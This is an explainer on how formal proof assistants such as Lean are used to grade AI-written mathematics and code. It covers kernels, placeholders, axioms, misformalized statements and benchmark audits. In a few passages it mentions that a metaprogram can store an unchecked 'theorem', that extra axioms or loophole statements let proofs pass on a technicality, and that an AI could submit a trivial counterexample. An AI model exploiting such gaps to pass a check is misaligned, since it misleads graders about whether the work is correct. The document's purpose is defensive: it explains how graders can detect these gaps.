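# Grading AI Mathematics and Code with Formal Proof Assistants

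## What a proof assistant checks and what a pass means

A person or an AI system using a proof assistant writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every logical step. Proof assistants have existed for more than half a century, but few people outside logic and computer science had a reason to use one until AI began producing mathematics and software faster than experts can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 articles with new results from many branches of mathematics. Its models had worked for about three hours on each, according to company figures cited in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), while a human referee can easily spend months on one such article.

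### Why expert work is hard to grade by hand

The Kepler conjecture shows that even competent, willing referees can be unable to check a whole proof by hand. Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the cannonball pyramid, which fills about 74 percent of it. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998 that combined ordinary argument with computer calculation. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that a panel of twelve referees worked on it for years until they "became exhausted and quit". The full proof was published nearly eight years after submission. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that even then the referees had not completely certified it. They had checked many individual claims and found them essentially correct, but could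 not check them all.

Programs pose the same difficulty, since correct output on past runs is weak evidence that a new run will be correct. For example, the Kepler proof used a Java program to list every possible shape of counterexample, and Hales and colleagues later found a bug in it. The original run had never reached the faulty code, so the published list was right, but the bug caused the program to miss two cases in an early draft of a revised proof.

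Mathematicians cannot verify every result they build on, so they normally rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes this habit as a "trust bottleneck". Reputation does not help much in judging the output of a language model, which can write a wrong argument as fluently as a right one.

A proof assistant takes over the part of the referee's job that exhausted the Kepler panel. The author has to supply a formal proof, one that a machine can check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The grader then runs the checker instead of following the argument.

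### One theorem from source text to verdict

Lean is the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians. The following small theorem adapts an example from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of its tutorial:

```
theorem pqp (P Q : Prop) (hP : P) (hQ : Q) : P ∧ Q ∧ P := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hP
  apply And.intro
  exact hQ
  exact hP
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement. P and Q can be any two propositions. The assumptions, named `hP` and `hQ`, are that P and Q hold, and the conclusion is "P and Q and P". The remaining lines are the proof, written as tactics, which are instructions for building a proof piece by piece. The first tactic splits the goal into two smaller ones, P and "Q and P". The second proves P using the assumption `hP`. The last three prove "Q and P" in the same way.

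Lean first parses this text into a tree. Then comes elaboration, the stage that translates what a person wrote into Lean's much simpler core language. It expands abbreviations, fills in whatever the author left implicit, and runs the tactics. Two things come out of it for this theorem, a fully explicit statement and a proof term, the complete low-level record of the proof:

```
statement:   ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → Q → P ∧ Q ∧ P
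proof term:  fun P Q hP hQ => ⟨hP, ⟨hQ, hP⟩⟩
```

Lean's logic is a type theory. Every expression has a type, as in many programming languages, where 7 might have the type "whole number". In Lean, a statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean therefore checks a proof by working out the type of an expression and comparing it with the type the author declared.

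The kernel, the small program inside Lean that finally accepts or rejects each proof, does this. It reads the term above as a function that takes P, Q and proofs of both, and returns a pair. The first entry, `hP`, has type P. The second is the pair of `hQ` and `hP`, which has type "Q and P". The whole pair therefore has type "P and Q and P", which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. If the term began with `hQ`, the kernel would reject it, because `hQ` is a proof of Q and the statement requires a proof of P there. The editor shows a blue double check mark beside an accepted theorem.

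### Why a faulty tactic does not let a false theorem through

Real tactics are far more complicated than the ones above. Some search through thousands of library theorems, others call procedures for arithmetic or algebra, and users write new ones all the time. They surely contain bugs, but these matter less than one might expect because the kernel checks only the finished term, not how it was found. The tutorial also gives a two-line script for the same theorem, which produces an identical proof term. If a tactic builds a bad term, it may still report success, but the term then fails the kernel's check. This design is usually called the de Bruijn criterion. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, concludes that nobody needs to trust tactics. For the same reason, nobody needs to trust an AI model that writes the proof.

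This protection can be bypassed, though a bug is unlikely to do so by accident. Tactics are programs, and Lean gives programs considerable access to its internals. A metaprogram (code that runs while a proof is being built) can use that access to store a "theorem" that the kernel never checked. To catch this, Lean's guide to validating proofs recommends separately rechecking the stored or exported proofs whenever their author might be trying to mislead. The guide includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

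Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants get the same protection from a different design, which Robin Milner devised for a system named LCF. In this design, "theorem" is a protected data type in the programming language, and only the kernel's own functions can create a value of that type. A tactic can call those functions in any order, but it has no other way to produce a theorem. The kernel of HOL Light has ten rules of inference and is a few hundred lines long. Since this approach needs no stored proof terms, Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, calls them dead weight in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Lean's developers keep them so that an independently written program can recheck them.

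### The statement and the proof

In conversation, mathematicians use "theorem" for both a claim and its proof. A proof assistant treats the two separately, and anyone who grades with one must do the same. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean and mathematics, gives the example of a flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement compiles in Lean because it is well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

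The mistake in this example is harmless to the grader, because no proof of the false statement will compile. A mistake is dangerous when it makes the statement weaker than intended or trivially true. A proof then exists, the kernel accepts it, and nothing in the output shows the mistake.

So a human still has to read the statement, and authors can make that easier or harder. The team that formalized the Kepler conjecture made it easier by counting balls instead of using density. Density is a limit involving volumes, so a reader would have had to check the formal definitions of both. The formal statement is that for every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the packing's centers. The error term cr² becomes negligible compared with r³ as the sphere grows, which gives the conjecture in its traditional form. A mathematician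 can compare those few lines with the original claim in minutes, while the proof is about half a million lines long. Some other statements are harder to check because they depend on thousands of lines of new definitions.

### What a pass establishes

A passed check means that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms used, provided that the trusted base works. The statement, the definitions, the axioms and the trusted base can each be faulty independently of the others.

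The simplest failure is an unfinished proof. Proof assistants have a placeholder command, `sorry` in Lean and `Admitted` in Rocq, that lets people writing long proofs leave parts for later and still compile the file. The proof assistant will accept a placeholder in place of a proof of any statement, even a false one. Lean prints a warning where a placeholder occurs, but the blue check marks still appear on a theorem if the placeholder is in another result it uses. To find those cases, the grader runs `#print axioms`, which lists everything the theorem assumes without proof, directly or through other theorems. A placeholder appears in that list as `sorryAx`.

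An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. Anyone can add one in a single line, and Lean cannot check whether it is true. Lean's *Axioms* shows the worst case, in which an author declares a false axiom and immediately derives 2 = 5. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, which are harmless. Propositional extensionality (`propext`) makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when 3 and 10 become the same number modulo 7. Choice (`Classical.choice`) picks an element from any collection known to be nonempty. Together they imply that every statement is either true or false. If `#print axioms` lists anything beyond these three, the proof guarantees the theorem only if the extra assumption is true.

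The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a passed check to mean what it appears to mean. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells audiences that "You only need to trust the small kernel", as in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). That is fair as a slogan, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives a longer list. It starts with Lean's logic, which there is good evidence to trust. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that this logic is free of contradiction exactly if standard set theory, extended with infinitely many very large infinite sets, is too. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, have since proved that the two systems agree on every statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The kernel is also on the list because, like any software, it can have bugs. In July 2026, a kernel bug let through an invalid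 disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The base also includes the operating system and the hardware, as well as Lean's parser and elaborator unless someone exports the proof and checks it outside Lean. Proofs that use native evaluation, which settles a step by running compiled code and trusting the answer, also depend on the compiler.

### What a pass leaves open

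A pass does not show that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena reports that, of about 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that does not state the article's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed so.

A pass also does not show that a prose argument accompanying the code is correct. An AI system that translates a flawed proof may repair it or prove the statement differently. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise this objection to OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. The Kepler team had formalized a reworked proof, so it declined to say that the original 1998 proof was free of error.

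A proof assistant cannot determine whether a result is new or interesting. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out, in the Simons Foundation article, that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. A proof can also pass without anyone understanding it. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the Proofs and Prompts essay, believes results that Lean has verified but regards his belief as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) asked readers whether they would be satisfied by a verified but incomprehensible proof of P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture in computer science.

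### From Automath to Lean

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began Automath, the first widely influential system of this kind, in the late 1960s. Milner's LCF followed in the 1970s, and HOL Light and Isabelle descend from it. Isabelle has strong automation, and people use it for both mathematics and software. Rocq, known as Coq until 2025, comes from the French research institute INRIA. Like Lean, it is based on a type theory and has a kernel that checks proof terms. De Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013. Its main attraction is Mathlib, a human-reviewed library that Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. By October 2026 Mathlib held nearly 300,000 theorems, which any new proof can cite (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

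Two further systems, Dafny and Verus, check programs. Dafny is a programming language in which the author writes a specification, a formal description of what the code must do, alongside the code. Verus lets authors do the same in Rust, a language popular for low-level software. Both translate whether the code meets its specification into logical formulas and pass these to an automatic solver. They normally produce no proof term for a small kernel to recheck, so the solver and the translation are part of the trusted base.

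The Kepler conjecture is again the best measure of how much work formalization took before AI. Hales launched the project in 2003, frustrated with the refereeing, and a large international team finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors and one more serious one. The work was too big for a single run of a single system, so the central theorem in HOL Light proves the conjecture only on the assumptions that several hundred inequalities hold and that the list of possible counterexamples is complete. The team proved the inequalities in separate HOL Light sessions, which took about 5,000 processor-hours, and proved the list complete in Isabelle. A grader who looked only at the central file would have seen a valid pass on a theorem that contained two large assumptions.

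In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. Work that once took a team a decade now takes days, although line counts somewhat overstate the difference between AI and human output because AI-written proofs tend to be long-winded. Hales mentions one of about 500,000 lines that was later cut to 200,000.

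## Deciding whether a piece of mathematics can be graded this way

Before any checking starts, a grader has to settle three things about a piece of mathematics:

1. whether anyone can write the statement with definitions the library already has;
2. whether the library contains the known results that the proof will cite;
3. if something is missing, what it costs to build and who vouches for the additions.

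Lean's library is Mathlib. By Hales's count in October 2026, it had over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. People can state a piece of mathematics without extra work only if Mathlib already has the definitions it needs, and their proofs can cite any theorem in the library.

### Stating the theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem passes easily. The flawed version described earlier needs only three more assumptions, that a, b and c are positive:

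```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 3 ≤ n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Nothing here goes beyond whole numbers, powers and inequalities, so a reader who knows the notation can check it in a minute.

The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, also has a short statement. It concerns smooth projective complex varieties, which are smooth shapes defined by polynomial equations in complex projective space. For each whole number k, the topology of such a shape X determines a vector space H²ᵏ(X, ℚ) that records certain holes in X. Some elements of this space, called Hodge classes, satisfy an extra condition that comes from the complex structure of X. Every shape of codimension k inside X that is defined by polynomials gives a Hodge class, through a rule called the cycle class map. The conjecture is that every Hodge class is a rational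 linear combination of classes produced this way.

Mathlib lacks the cycle class map needed to state the Hodge conjecture. A contributor has proposed a formal statement of the conjecture for *Formal Conjectures* (2026), Google DeepMind's public collection of problems written in Lean. In November 2026, that statement depended on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, according to Xena. A grader has to read the definitions in those lines as part of the statement. Many statements fall between Fermat's Last Theorem and the Hodge conjecture in how much code they need beyond Mathlib. The *Formal Conjectures* repository keeps 251 files of definitions and lemmas that its problems need and Mathlib lacks, and its maintainers contribute these to Mathlib over time.

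*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much research mathematics Mathlib can express. The team read the 207 papers that the *Annals*, a top journal in pure mathematics, published between 2020 and mid-2026, and rated how hard each main theorem would be to state in Lean. Forty papers (19 percent) got the easiest rating, which means that Mathlib already has every relevant definition. Thirty (14 percent) rely on definitions that would take a major research project to formalize. The other 137 fall in between.

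The team then spent ten months writing formal statements for 50 of the papers, and added missing definitions to Mathlib along the way. Coverage varied widely by field (a paper can count in more than one):

| Field | Papers | Stated in Lean | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 | 15% |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| Differential geometry | 27 | 3 | 11% |
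| Group theory | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Topological and Lie groups | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Probability | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 10 | 6 | 60% |

These shares understate what is possible, because the team started with the easiest papers and stopped at 50. They also don't show gaps within fields. Number theory does fairly well, but theorems about automorphic representations and Shimura varieties, two of its central subjects, are often "essentially impossible to even state right now". Browning and colleagues say the same of symplectic, Riemannian and Kähler geometry, Lie theory, intersection theory, infinity categories and moduli stacks.

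Some obstacles would remain even with a better library, because authors in some fields leave out conventions their readers already know. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation can be a function that satisfies the equation at every point or one of several weaker kinds of object, and the paper does not always make clear which. When the team could not tell what a theorem meant, it had to ask the authors.

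### Finding the results the proof will cite

A statement that is easy to write can have a proof that depends on an enormous amount of other mathematics. Several of the *Annals* theorems about finite groups have elementary statements, but their proofs rely on the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up more than ten thousand pages. In August 2026, the team posted its 50 statements on LeanEval, a public leaderboard for AI formalization. By October 2, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 28 of the 36 statements rated easiest to state and for all 11 in the next group, so ease of stating did not predict ease of proving in this small sample.

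The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, shows how much missing background can lengthen a formalization. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, explains that the new argument is short but rests on class field theory, a large body of number theory that Mathlib did not contain. One formalization that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while a complete one took 1.2 million.

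The shorter version may be good enough for a grader. If the assumed results are well established, a pass still shows that the new part of the argument works. But the grader must then read the formal versions of the assumed results as carefully as the main theorem. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI pipeline that formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, and only two of the formalizations needed no extra axioms. When a paper relied heavily on outside results, its formalization assumed them. The list of assumptions can also reveal a problem in the paper itself. In one case, the leftover axiom marked a step missing from the source, and experts confirmed a gap in the published proof. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, keeps a public ledger of the "megatheorems" its papers cite and warns that people still need to verify how these theorems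 are formulated.

To find out what a library contains, a grader can copy the method in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026), which audits one fixed version of Mathlib. For each result found, a file contains a `#check` command with the result's name, and the command fails if a later version removes or renames the result. The version matters because Mathlib changes quickly. For example, it gained a definition of convergence in distribution, a basic notion of probability theory, only in October 2025. It is harder to show that a result is missing than that it is present, since the only evidence is that searches returned nothing.

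The audit separates three kinds of gap, which take very different amounts of work to fill. Missing assembly means the ingredients are available, but someone has to combine them in a short argument. Missing packaging means the result is available, but in a form the new proof cannot use directly. Missing mathematics means the result is not available in any form, and the grader faces work on the scale that class field theory required.

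### Building what is missing

The work required has fallen sharply in 2026. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes formalizing several major results on partial differential equations with collaborators over two to three weeks, using AI to translate the mathematics into Lean. One was the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which limits how badly solutions of the equations of fluid flow can behave. Its formalization took roughly 48 hours and ran to 414,000 lines. Formalizing a 145-page paper of Armstrong's own took about 36 hours. Browning and colleagues had stated only two of 29 theorems in this field. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (November 2026), offers a basic set of prompts for any paper that is under 150 pages and self-contained apart from what Mathlib covers.

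Machines have not made it equally easy to check that new definitions are right. People with the relevant expertise review every addition to Mathlib, and their time is limited. Commelin (2026), a Mathlib maintainer speaking for himself, wrote in February that AI code is so easy to generate that it is unclear why people should spend time reviewing it. He saw no point in risking the library's reputation by adopting large amounts of code that "hasn't been battle-tested". Mathlib is also the wrong place for most theorems that assume a known result instead of proving it, although he is happy for those to be kept in other repositories.

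Tau Ceti is a Lean library that tries to grow faster by giving up human review of its code. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, is incubating it with the Mathlib Initiative. Humans write the review rubrics and the roadmaps for what mathematics to formalize and how. AI systems write all the Lean code and review each other's contributions. The rubrics include checks for misformalizations (formal statements that do not mean what the informal ones mean) and for vacuously true statements. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the library had over 3 million lines by mid-October 2026, more than Mathlib. Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions and does not submit code to it, but Mathlib's contributors may take and rework any of Tau Ceti's code.

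The project's documentation calls AI-formalized definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and says that trust should come from use. If a definition is wrong, theorems that should follow from it will often be false, and attempts to prove them will fail. Successful use is therefore good evidence for a definition with a rich theory built on it, but weaker evidence for one that few theorems use. AI reviewers may also miss the same errors as AI authors. For instance, Tau Ceti's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of key definitions, and Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

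A grader does not have to accept or reject such a library as a whole. If the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, the proof can use any number of unreviewed ones, because the kernel still checks that the conclusion follows. A badly chosen definition inside a proof may make the proof fail or become roundabout, but it cannot change what the theorem says. A human needs to review only the definitions that the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. Using Tau Ceti's results in a proof is therefore fairly safe, but using its definitions to state a theorem is much riskier.

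The same applies to the largest such library. In November 2026 the company Axiom released 16 million lines of Lean, written by AI agents, that formalize the Stacks Project, an open reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains that the field had been hard to formalize because a modern proof may depend on a long chain of theorems before its main argument begins. Each Lean declaration links to the matching entry in the original text, so a reviewer knows which entry to check it against but still has to compare the two.

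### How the filter biases a benchmark

People who build benchmarks usually check how much each candidate problem requires beyond Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and drop those that require too much. For the ArXivLean benchmark, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a language model picks claims from the abstracts of recent papers and is instructed to reject any that "would likely require substantial bespoke infrastructure not already standard in Mathlib". Lean's rules for LeanEval allow "a page or so of additional setup". The condition was stricter for the 200 graduate-level problems in *FormalProofBench* (2026), where current Mathlib had to suffice for both the statement and the proof.

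The result can look very different from mathematics as a whole. Number theory and combinatorics account for over half of the 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures*. Algebraic geometry accounts for only 180, about 2 percent, although it is the largest field in the *Annals* sample, with about a quarter of the papers. Mathlib's coverage is part of the reason, but the benchmark's creators also acknowledge a preference for famous conjectures and for the problems of Paul Erdős, many of which are in number theory and combinatorics. Recruiting formalizers with varied interests can reduce the imbalance, as in *FormalProofBench*, which has 34 problems in probability and 23 in number theory.

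The filter also favors certain types of problem within a field. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. An AI model chose 500 of them from 2,649, partly because they seemed good candidates for automated proof. Most involve only integers and elementary operations, so they carry little risk of misformalization. That is a sensible reason to choose them, but solving them requires little skill in handling complicated definitions. Research often introduces new definitions, and TaoBench (abstract in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*) tests whether AI provers can cope with them. It builds undergraduate analysis from scratch, without Mathlib's standard definitions.

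*AutoformBench* (2026) makes the most deliberate attempt to avoid the filter. It uses theorems from advanced course materials that lie beyond Mathlib's direct coverage. Paid experts with at least a PhD formalized the definitions and lemmas needed to state them, and the AI has to build the missing theory. Even so, the benchmark keeps to topics with enough existing material nearby for an AI to make progress in a limited run. A high score on any of these benchmarks is therefore evidence about mathematics close to the library. Browning and colleagues' selection is unusually easy to judge because they also published difficulty ratings and field counts for the papers they left out.

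### Formalizing everything quickly or carefully

Most of these difficulties would shrink if all known mathematics were in one library. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project in September 2026 to build such a library, and estimates it would take on the order of 10 billion lines of Lean.

Asher supports the project and argues that delay is wasteful, since machines can safely build only on what someone has formalized. Each large project now formalizes its own background in a form that others cannot use. The Fermat formalization, for example, proves many prerequisites only in the special cases it needs. Asher wants the foundations formalized once, in a public library that has one definition of each concept, links each statement to its informal source, and is not owned by any single company.

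*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is by seven prominent members of the Lean community who want almost all of mathematics formalized, with AI's help, but are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as fast as possible. Most of the theorems are not in doubt, so a machine's confirmation adds little. They care more about whether mathematicians can use the result to generalize theorems, connect fields and improve concepts. Their main example is a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in eight dimensions. The company Math, Inc. finished an AI-written version first, but the original team found it easier to start again, with plenty of help from AI, than to clean up that code. They consider a lousy formalization of existing results worse than none, and argue that a huge library nobody uses would waste money and could also discourage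 good research and disrupt the habits it depends on.

Formalizing mathematics carefully need not take generations. In *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, a review of their essay, Alonso (2026) notes their estimate that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years. They ask for public review, human-managed libraries, and standards that contributors meet from the start, because they think leaving bad code to fix later is counterproductive. They also want more resources for Tau Ceti, so they do not oppose AI-written libraries as such.

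Both sides want a shared, reusable library, but they differ mainly on how much harm a bad first version would do. If AI keeps making formal code easier to produce, replacing a poor library may take little work, and the sphere-packing team did replace the code it disliked. The other side replies that a bad library could use up the money, attention and credit that a good one needs, and that easier code production would not solve that problem. Nobody has yet tried this at near the proposed scale, so there is little evidence either way.

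The case against hasty formalization is weaker for grading than for mathematics in general, because a grader who needs to know whether a new proof is right can use ugly code once and never open it again. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was useful, since the accompanying prose was mostly incomprehensible. Their argument against haste still applies fully to definitions, which every later grader will have to rely on.

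### Work with no theorem to check

A proof assistant can check answers to some questions that are not stated as theorems. For a question such as "What is the smallest n with this property?", *Formal Conjectures* leaves one blank for the number and another for a proof that it is correct. Other mathematical work cannot be put in a form that a proof assistant can check. Tau Ceti's documentation quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston on this point: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

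The value of a definition is the clearest example of something a proof assistant can't grade. Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators rebuilt algebraic geometry around a new kind of object, the scheme, which let mathematicians do geometry over number systems where it had previously made little sense. Lean can confirm that the definition of a scheme is well-formed, but it would also accept a useless variant. Mathematicians learned the value of schemes from decades of proofs that relied on them, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

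Lean can check that a new conjecture is well-formed, and a later proof or disproof may settle whether it is true, but a grader can't use either to judge whether the conjecture was a good question. If attempts to prove and disprove it both fail, the grader learns little, since some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

Heuristic arguments can't be graded this way either, because they depend on judgments that Lean can't check. For example, about one in every ln N whole numbers near N is prime. If primes were scattered at random with that frequency, there would be roughly N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2, and this number grows without limit. With a correction for divisibility by small primes, this reasoning predicts the actual counts very well. Lean could check a theorem about random sets of numbers, but the argument also depends on the judgment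 that the primes behave like a random set.

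## Writing the formal statement and checking that it says what was meant

Lean compiles the flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier without reporting an error. It cannot check whether the statement is the right one, because the intended theorem exists only in ordinary language or in someone's head.

A formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows a, b and c to be zero is false, so nobody can prove it. But graders often let an AI system disprove a statement instead, and a system that submitted the counterexample a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 would pass.

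In February 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao listed ways a Lean proof written by an AI without supervision from a Lean expert can be unsatisfactory or even worthless as a certificate. The proof may add axioms beyond the standard three or rely on malicious metaprogramming. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that lets someone prove the claim on a technicality, and Tao sees a particular risk of this when an AI wrote the statement too. Software can detect extra axioms and most tampering, but only a reader who knows the mathematics can judge the statement. Boris Alexeev, who has used AI to formalize solutions to Erdős problems, said in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, that he considers misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

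### Kinds of misformalization

Many errors come from conventions that Lean needs and ordinary mathematics does not. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of its type, so the libraries define one where a mathematician would say "undefined". In Lean, 2/0 = 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. The identity n − m + m = n is therefore false for natural numbers when m is larger than n. For example, 0 − 1 + 1 = 1. A contributor to *Formal Conjectures* made a similar mistake in defining polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The definition required coefficient i to be odd for every i, but in Lean a polynomial has coefficient zero at every power above its degree, so no polynomial satisfied the definition.

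If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the theorem is vacuous. It applies to nothing, and any conclusion follows. The contradiction is often harder to spot than assuming both n < 3 and n > 5. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem from the benchmark CombiBench that assumed N was the smallest period of a sequence. The formal version required that no number below N be a period. Every sequence trivially has period 0, so nothing could satisfy the assumption.

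A theorem can also be nearly vacuous. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found an example in the history of a Lean library on statistical learning. The theorem is about a running total whose next step has average zero, given everything known so far. The formal version mistakenly also required the next step to be already known. The average of a known quantity is that quantity, so every step had to be zero, and the theorem covered only totals that never change.

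Quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") are easy to misplace. Erdős problem 274 asks whether there is a group that can be divided exactly into several cosets (shifted copies of subgroups), all of different sizes. The first formal version in *Formal Conjectures* put "for every group" in front of the whole question, so a single yes or no had to be right for all groups. It also used a library definition of "partition" that only requires the parts to generate the group together, while the problem requires them to cover it.

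Notation can mislead a reader who knows every symbol. In problem 1054, misplaced parentheses made Lean take the limit superior of the statement "f(n)/n = ∞" instead of the quantity f(n)/n. A theorem's text can also look normal when earlier lines in the file redefine notation, or even the addition of natural numbers, or declare contradictory variables. A typing error can go unnoticed too, because Lean's auto-implicit feature turns an undeclared name into a new hidden variable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching this feature off.

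Problems that ask for an answer need special care. *Sage* (2026) describes two loopholes. If the formal version of "determine all x with property P" requires only that a set of solutions exists, a solver can offer "the set of all x with property P" and prove it correct. If a yes-or-no question becomes "P or not P", a prover can prove it in one step by the law of excluded middle, without finding out which is true. For "find the smallest value", *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns against statements that require a proof that the answer has the property but not that it is the smallest.

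*Formal Conjectures* closes part of this gap by giving the answer a separate blank with a fixed type. Without the type, a solver asked for the value of 1/2 · 2 could answer 0 by treating the numbers as natural numbers, where 1/2 rounds down to 0. But "the smallest n with property P" is an expression of the right type too, so a person still has to judge whether the submitted expression answers the question or just restates it.

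The last kind of error is already in the source. Authors leave out trivial exceptions that readers will fill in, so a faithful translation omits them too. Browning and colleagues found missing assumptions in seven of the 50 *Annals* papers whose theorems they formalized. In one, the theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0.

*Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 misformalizations that its maintainers had fixed. In 48 percent, the formalizer had misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier. Another 35 percent came from Lean's treatment of types and operations, and 3 percent from the way Lean parses text. The remaining 13 percent or so came from unstated conventions or mistakes in the source.

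### Error rates in published benchmarks

Audits of the older benchmarks found errors in a large share of the formal statements, even though people wrote most of them by hand. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the formal and informal versions of all 488 competition problems in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark. They found discrepancies in more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen statements were unprovable as written. Many of the others were easier than the original problem because they gave away the answer, added a helpful assumption or left out part of the task. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found mistakes in 118 of 371 Lean 4 statements, or 32 percent.

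Expert review lowers the rate of misformalization but doesn't eliminate it. An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that were unfaithful, which the project's maintainers treat as a lower bound. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. Only those last three could lead a grader to pass a proof that doesn't establish the intended claim. Browning and colleagues report that the project had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations by October 2026. After a detailed human review of their own 50 statements, an audit by AI models found formalization mistakes in 11 of them.

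Ammanamanchi and colleagues automatically checked about 10,000 statements from 13 versions of five benchmarks. Their programs look for risky patterns. When they find a division, for example, they use Lean's automation to try to prove that the denominator cannot be zero, and they report a finding if the attempt fails. Most of the 4,833 findings are only warnings. In 398 cases the checkers established a definite fault, such as a counterexample, a contradiction among the assumptions or an unsound axiom. Half of these were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. The versions also overlap heavily, so the totals are not error rates.

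Formal statements written by AI compile far more often than they match the intended meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2, a model about a year old, on translating 227 graduate-level statements. Its translations compiled in 87 percent of cases and were faithful to the original in 58 percent.

### Problems solved in an unintended reading

In late 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this version was weaker than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. The formal statement also included a hypothesis that did not belong there, although *Formal Conjectures* notes that the proof never used it. Removing the hypothesis therefore left the proof valid, but the proof still did not solve the harder problem.

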